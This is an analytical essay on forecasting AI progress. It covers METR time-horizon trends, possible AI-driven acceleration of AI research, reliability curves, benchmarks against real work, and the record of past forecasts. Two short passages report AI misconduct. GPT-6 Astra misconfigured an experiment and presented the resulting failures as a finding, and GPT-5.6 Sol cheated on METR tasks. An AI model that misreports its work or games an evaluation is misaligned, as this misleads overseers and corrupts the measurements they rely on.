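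Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But even a tenfold gain doesn't by itself meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's new trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If the gain grew from none to tenfold over those 29 points, each point added about 8%, which is close to the earlier estimate of 9% and well short of the required 15%. This assumes that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on the ECI, and that recent points added no more than earlier ones. Even below the threshold, progress could keep accelerating as long as companies keep adding chips.

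*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three steps. Better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed.

Davidson's view of the second step has changed less. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without more chips, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". He is less convinced than the AI Futures Project appears to be.

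### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, responded to the assessment with a simpler explanation. The break of 2024 was really a break in OpenAI's models, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate roughly doubled in late 2025. So each company sped up once, at different times, and the frontier has not doubled its speed twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, only a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

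Anthropic's scores in Epoch AI's table fit the timing. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

But the earlier rate doesn't fit this explanation well. If Anthropic had not yet benefited from reasoning training, its models should have improved by about 6 points a year, as non-reasoning models did. They improved twice as fast, and Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation could still hold if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale at first and increased it sharply only later. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it spends on each stage of training.

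METR concludes that other causes contributed in late 2025, which is consistent with part of the objection. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment thinks a cause other than AI is more likely, but the name of that cause is redacted.

The size of the break also depends on how one draws the lines, as dprkay found by redrawing METR's chart in several ways. Claude Mythos may have brought a one-off jump because Mythos models are larger than Claude Opus models, and allowing for that jump reduces the change of slope from 1.9 to between 1.6 and 1.7. A line through the Opus models alone rises by almost 35 points a year. One likely reason for this fast rise is that Anthropic can train Opus on the output of Mythos. The rate probably can't last, because the Opus line would soon cross the line for the larger Mythos models.

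dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, the rate has been rising gradually, as a feedback loop would predict. A late start on reinforcement learning would more naturally produce one change followed by a steady rate. The data are too few and too noisy to settle it.

### Which stretch of the past to use

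After the rate of progress changes, a forecast depends on where the forecaster starts the record. In METR's long record, time horizons double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. If the horizon is now 40 hours, in two years it would be about 435 hours (two and a half working months) at the slower rate, or 4,000 hours (two working years) at the faster one.

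It takes time to recognise a change in the rate of progress. METR mentioned in its original study, in March 2025, that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had evidence from only six models. The revised measurements that confirmed the faster rate came out in January 2026. Anyone who waited for that confirmation would have used the slower rate for well over a year after it stopped being accurate.

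Forecasts from a shorter record are noisier. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors gives a two-year forecast a typical error of a factor of 2.3 with six years of data, 2.5 with three years and 3.4 with one, assuming yearly shocks of the same size as earlier. Choosing the wrong rate in the example above changes the answer by a factor of nine. So when there is good evidence of a break, as there is for 2024, it is usually better to drop the older data. The extra noise is harder to justify when the evidence is a handful of models from one company.

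If AI is now speeding up its own development, next year's rate of progress will depend on how good next year's models are at research, so neither a long nor a short record of past progress is enough to predict it.

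## From a rising score to useful work

Someone who forecasts the time horizon correctly still doesn't know whether an AI system will be useful for a particular job. A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, and a computer can grade most of the tasks used to measure the trend. A job may also depend on one ability that doesn't improve at the same rate as the average.

### From half the time to almost always

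Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the level that press accounts gave for leading models in November 2026. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out how short a task must be for the agent to succeed more often. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

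*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, with *h* as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that an agent can complete with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about 13 hours, the 99% horizon about 35 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon three and a half minutes.

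The 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon. That would take three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, or 22 months if they double every 3.6 months. Both estimates assume that horizons at every level of reliability grow at the same pace. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord's formula implies such a match, since halving the failure rate doubles every horizon.

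How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on how easily someone can catch its mistakes. Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours and a cheap agent gets it right half the time. If a person can check the result in four hours and redo the failures, the task takes 24 hours of human work on average. If checking takes 20 hours, using the agent saves no time.

### Where the constant rate fails

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is close enough for noisy data. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the formula makes them about three times shorter. The fit is worse for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's fitted curve gives little more than one. Correcting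 for failures on easy tasks raises METR's figure only to just over two hours.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's results with a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When *k* is below 1, success falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, *k* was significantly below 1 for every model and usually about 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two curves give very different results at high reliability:

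| Required success rate | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Weibull (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve predicts a higher chance of success than a constant failure rate does. For a 160-hour task, it predicts 20% rather than 6%. People had a still lower *k*, about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

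The two-minute figure is also unreliable. Hamilton found that METR's own logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and their 99% horizons can differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Ord's title also goes further than the data allow. A curve with *k* below 1 can arise because some tasks are easier than others of the same length, so it doesn't prove that agents fail less often as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 41% of 40-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 17% on 80-hour tasks, but the true figure is 29%, because almost all the successes at that length are on the easier kind.

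Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant failure rates across tasks could have produced the whole curve. Failure rates that rise during a task could also have produced it. The difference matters because, if failure rates vary between tasks, users can learn which kinds an agent handles well and hand over only those. GPT-5 either always solved or always failed many of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that tasks do differ a great deal.

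The formula also assumes that a step is as hard in a long task as in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. A second small model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and larger models on realistic work might behave differently. But in these experiments, multiplying the success rates of short tasks would have overestimated success on the long one.

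### Work that a computer can't grade

Tasks that can be checked automatically make it easier to train and test models, so the tasks on which developers can improve models fastest are also the easiest to chart. Most jobs include work that is hard to check this way. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole rather than scored by an algorithm.

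SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in open-source software and pass if the project's tests run correctly. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers of such projects would have refused to merge roughly half of the passing changes. An agent that scores 80% on the benchmark might therefore produce acceptable changes for only about 40% of the faults. The finding applies to agents working without feedback from maintainers, whereas a human contributor whose change is refused can usually read the comments and try again.

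If the acceptable share stayed at half, the benchmark would overstate what agents can do but not how fast they improve. The share could also rise after the test score has reached its ceiling, and the benchmark would not show that improvement.

Even on work that is easy to check, agents can run out of ideas. In July 2026 METR tested agents on the contest, described earlier, to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two regular contestants said that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500. METR calculated the budget below which an agent achieves more than people would for the same money. After runs costing more than $10,000, that budget ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model.

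The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR remeasured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though only about 70% of the best models' changes seemed good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. METR compares an agent to an apple picker who quickly takes the apples within reach but can't get the rest by returning to the same tree. METR's setup was probably inefficient, but METR doubts that cheaper runs would have made the maximum improvement much larger.

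METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble the parts of AI research in which someone has to decide what is worth measuring. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more work to understand them.

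Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, but every task counted as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the result.

Some of the faults were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

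The overall result did not change in November, when Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* But in October Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, models will keep failing the remaining ones, however much of the original work they have taken over.

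Records of everyday use also point to a large gap. By Naam's figures, the 80% horizons that benchmark scores imply are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of that gap could come from requests nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks people assign are impossible or too unclear to complete, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under the Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, the agent's 94% horizon is about a ninth of its 80% horizon. So a modest share of bad requests could account for a factor of nine, leaving a factor of almost four unexplained.

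### Finished projects for clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives much stronger evidence that progress reaches real work. It tests AI agents on 240 projects, in 23 fields, that freelancers had completed for pay. People judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality, and 36% involved incomplete or malformed work.

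Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Out of 240 projects, that is a rise from six to 99. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. People grade the work in this index, so the rise suggests that AI is also improving at work a computer can't check.

The jump is easier to understand if a project has 20 independent parts and one bad part spoils it. An agent that gets each part right 83.2% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects, while one that gets each part right 95.7% of the time would complete about 41%. An employer who saw only finished projects would think for a long time that the agents were nearly useless, even while their accuracy on each part was improving steadily.

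The rise is hard to extrapolate, like that of any score. Repeating the gain in percentage points would bring the index to 80% by the end of 2027, while repeating it in log-odds would bring it to 95%. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is better, and the remaining projects may need abilities that agents still lack, such as judging how an animation looks.

The index and Epoch's trial are compatible, since Fable 5.2 can do four in ten freelance projects and still fall short of an employee. A freelancer's brief has to contain most of what an outsider needs to know. An employee also relies on past conversations, the house style and a sense of what colleagues will want next, so a score on freelance projects probably overestimates how well a model would do a job inside an organisation.

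### Predicting one ability

Averages over hundreds of tasks also hide large differences between abilities. For instance, progress on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration while progress on broader measures sped up. Anyone predicting that the next model will fix a particular fault needs to know how the relevant ability improves.

Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply in larger versions. Loss falls smoothly with scale, so a forecaster who followed only the loss would have had no warning of the jump.

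Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
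|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

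This is a good explanation of why many jumps looked abrupt, but the jumps still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so an all-or-nothing score is right for that task. Researchers should also track a finer measure as an early warning, but this works only if they know which measure to use and how it relates to the result people want.

On a multiple-choice test, a model can assign more probability to the right answer than its predecessor did and still get the question wrong. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 25%, so it answers correctly. A better-trained version might raise the right option to 35% but the wrong one to 40%, and so answer incorrectly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argued in 2024 that forecasts of multiple-choice accuracy therefore also have to predict how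 probability moves among the wrong options.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results to test how often simple forecasts work. Performance on a task followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely. The models were fairly small, so they may not yet have begun to learn some of the harder tasks.

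Later work is more encouraging, though under narrower conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of text to model size. A simple formula relating accuracy directly to training compute worked well on several popular benchmarks. It also extrapolated better than the usual method of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss.

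These findings are consistent if a single ability is predictable mainly when the training method stays the same and some existing models can already partly do the task. A company planning its next model may be able to make such a prediction, but a customer usually can't, because developers change the training data and reinforcement learning between versions without saying how. Developers can also train a model to correct a specific fault once enough people complain about it, so that fault may disappear much sooner than the general trend suggests.

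The size of a job doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. Thomas Kwa, who discussed the result in a note for METR, says he still doesn't know why.

### Fast gains and slow effects

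An AI may be able to do a task reliably, but it affects the economy only once people use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

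None of the tests described above measures adoption, so they support the second point better than the first. The case for slow adoption rests on the range of tasks that jobs involve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but adds that such tasks are only one part of most jobs. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to examine patients, decide who is liable for errors and persuade its doctors to change their routines, and a higher model score doesn't speed up any of this work.

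The best reply is that the most important user of AI may be the AI industry, which has few of these obstacles. Its work is mostly digital, its staff want the newest tools, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article on OpenAI's internal data, reports that top researchers there run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. They probably wouldn't spend that much if unreliable help were worthless to them.

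On this view, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold back the technology. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, but Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that the company has already crossed it. If AI then became good enough to join an organisation as a new employee does, by reading the files and asking questions, employers would have much less to reorganise.

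Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They therefore disagree with the optimists largely about whether AI can do the open-ended parts of research, such as choosing what to study. The useless test designs in METR's trial suggest that AI couldn't do these parts in November 2026. Davidson nevertheless expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than he did before METR's assessment, because AI is already much better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

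## How past extrapolations turned out

Since 2021, forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, industries and public opinion have been wrong in both directions. The most famous failed forecasts, about thinking machines, driverless cars and radiologists, were too optimistic, but they were not based on a measured trend in AI ability.

### Mathematics tests, 2021 to 2023

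In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question, using methods that included base rates, trends and expert opinion. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of math contest problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). In log-odds, the score rose about four times as much as they had expected.

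Google's Minerva published its record-breaking result on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Progress on a single benchmark can come in jumps, so the accuracy of a forecast for one date depends partly on luck.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57% and models reached about 68%, and on a test of recognising actions in video. They slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the model. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that models would beat 50.3% by 2026.

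Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022. He looked at past trends, listed specific improvements researchers might make, and estimated how many points each would add. The MATH score for June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score at the 66th. Steinhardt admits in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he forgot larger models would also train on more data. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

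The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 would exceed 55%. Models passed that level by June 2023. Many superforecasters had apparently missed Minerva's result, and they raised their forecasts in the second round. The tournament also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

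Steinhardt ranks himself and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, roughly level, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and he is grading himself. Still, he gives a plausible reason why the experts did better than he had expected. He had formed his low opinion of them from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament asked for numbers and rewarded accuracy.

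### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her estimate because recent progress might have been faster.

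In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. On 5 March Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), to withdraw her earlier forecast, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

One reason was that people can divide long projects into parts. Several programmers can work on a month-long project at once, though it is hard for them to share the debugging of a single failing test. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might manage others and keep a much larger project going. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

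According to press accounts of METR's November update, leading models have a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. That is well above Cotra's January median but at the edge of the range she considered likely. Her March guess now looks too high, although the year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks. She raised her January forecast partly because of the very imprecise estimate for Opus 4.6, so she may have raised it too much.

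Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, five that she thought 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades them as of 13 August. AI systems had already finished a Pokémon game and scored full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, each of which she had thought 80% likely. None had organised a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought 20% likely. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She delegated much of the grading to two AI models.

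### The plateau expected after GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025. Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether today's AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that larger pretraining runs no longer produced large gains and that companies had turned to refining existing models, which would bring only small improvements. That November, Marcus (2025) called scaling "largely played out" in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* and expected demand for AI to fall as a result.

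Newport was largely right that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, and it picked up again only in early 2026. But OpenAI's ECI scores kept rising throughout, because reinforcement learning improved its models far more than he allowed for.

Progress sped up on several measures after August 2025. The time horizon grew from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 40 hours in fifteen months, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from almost nothing to about 41%. Demand did not fall, since Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project.

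Marcus's other claim, that language models would remain unreliable, has held up better. Hong found them unreliable when testing them on Epoch AI's own work. But evidence of unreliability does little to support the prediction that their abilities would plateau.

The disappointment also had little basis in METR's measurements. Doubling every seven months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would have brought the horizon to about 1 hour 40 minutes that August, and GPT-5 exceeded that. In the same month as Newport's article, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. He still lowered his expectations, because he had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, a level they passed about six months later.

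In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* made the more moderate prediction that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. The pace reported in November was still about the same as when the post appeared.

### Thinking machines, driverless cars and radiologists

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Early programs could prove theorems in logic and play board games, but nobody had a way to measure how those successes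 related to human work in general.

Forecasters could base their predictions about driverless cars on working prototypes. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By late 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Marcus noted that Waymo still served only a tiny percentage of the world's cities and did not make a profit.

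A prototype self-driving car that does well for an afternoon gives little information about rare accidents. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a company needs a very long record to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. AI agents with a long 50% horizon and a very short 99% horizon have a similar problem. Here the threshold claim was wrong mostly about timing, since driverless taxis did arrive, but later and in fewer places than their makers had promised.

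In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016 and used AI to help them. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

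Even if he had been right about images, his advice would not have followed from that. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and reading each scan faster can lead hospitals to order more scans. His forecast combined a claim about ability with a claim about employment, and he gave no separate argument for the second.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Many of its forecasts were specific enough to check. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the top score reached 74.5%.

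The same team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months. The 65% figure averages categories of predictions; averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of them were about compute. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

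In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. It had dropped some older forecasts from the calculation, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that events were catching up with the scenario. The team's biggest error was to expect much more public concern about AI than there was. The scenario also described China merging its AI projects, which had not happened.

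How accurate the time-horizon forecast looks depends on which version is used. The published graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's figure of 25 minutes, and a commenter called it strong evidence against the scenario. The AI Futures Project later said the graph contained an error. The project estimated that progress was at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but at 104% of the pace on a central path from its underlying model. The corrected path may represent the team's model better, but the published graph is the fairer test of what the team told readers, because it was the only version they had in 2025.

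By November 2026, some critics were complaining that AI 2027 had predicted progress too slow, and others that it had predicted progress too fast. Mowshowitz described the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as those observed in OpenAI's own work and 114 times as long as Google's. Both can be right, because METR's main public evidence was a rise in test scores, while Naam looked at success on assigned work.

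### Testing the seven-month trend

Starting from GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 10 hours in November 2026. Press accounts of the update by Kinniment and colleagues give a figure of about 40 hours, which models on the old trend would not have reached until early 2028.

METR changed its tasks twice during that period, however. The revision of January 2026 put GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours. The table shows how much the projection depends on the starting level and the doubling time:

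| GPT-5's horizon | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 17 min | 7 months | 10 hours |
| 3 h 32 min | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2 h 17 min | 135 days (Greenblatt's figure for 2025) | 24 hours |
| 3 h 32 min | 131 days (METR's figure for models since 2023) | 40 hours |
| 3 h 32 min | 89 days (METR's figure for models since 2024) | 124 hours |

The fourth projection matches the reported level almost exactly. METR had published both inputs to this projection by the end of January 2026, so a forecaster could have made it ten months in advance. But the same publication supported the fifth projection, which is three times too high, and a forecaster could not have told from it which doubling time would hold. The close match is also partly luck, since the 40 hours is a round figure from a different set of tasks.

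The outcome used to check an extrapolation can itself be uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon depended heavily on how to count attempts in which it cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, a gap equal to 32 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. METR considers the higher figure outside the range in which its test is reliable. The lower figure is close to the roughly 10 hours that the seven-month trend from GPT-5's revised horizon gives for that month.

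Extrapolating the long-run trend underestimated progress, but it was more accurate than predicting that progress was about to stop. Even the trend's lowest projection was a fourfold increase in fifteen months.

### Trends, judgement and the thing predicted

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict both test scores and social effects, which allows a broader comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for the end of 2025. The starting values include scores from OpenAI's o3 where available.

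| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human reference = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repair | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
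| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often said that the test was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous. On this benchmark, extrapolating the trend would probably have been more accurate than reasoning about why it might not continue.

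Revenue was almost twice the forecast. The forecast started from an out-of-date figure, but even the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion if revenue had tripled, as the more optimistic respondents assumed. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Planned Obsolescence reports a similar pattern in the forecasts of Cotra, who came third in the survey. Her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high, and her revenue forecast was much too low.

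Good short-term forecasts also don't show who is right about the long term, because people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for the following decade. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 made short-term forecasts that were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected it later.

Trend lines can fail badly even over a few months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the model's horizon on tasks done without writing out its reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the tests are close to saturation and the figure could be as low as 8. The same team had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models' horizons on such tasks would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The trend was carefully measured, but the forecast was too slow by at least a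 year, and perhaps by more than three.

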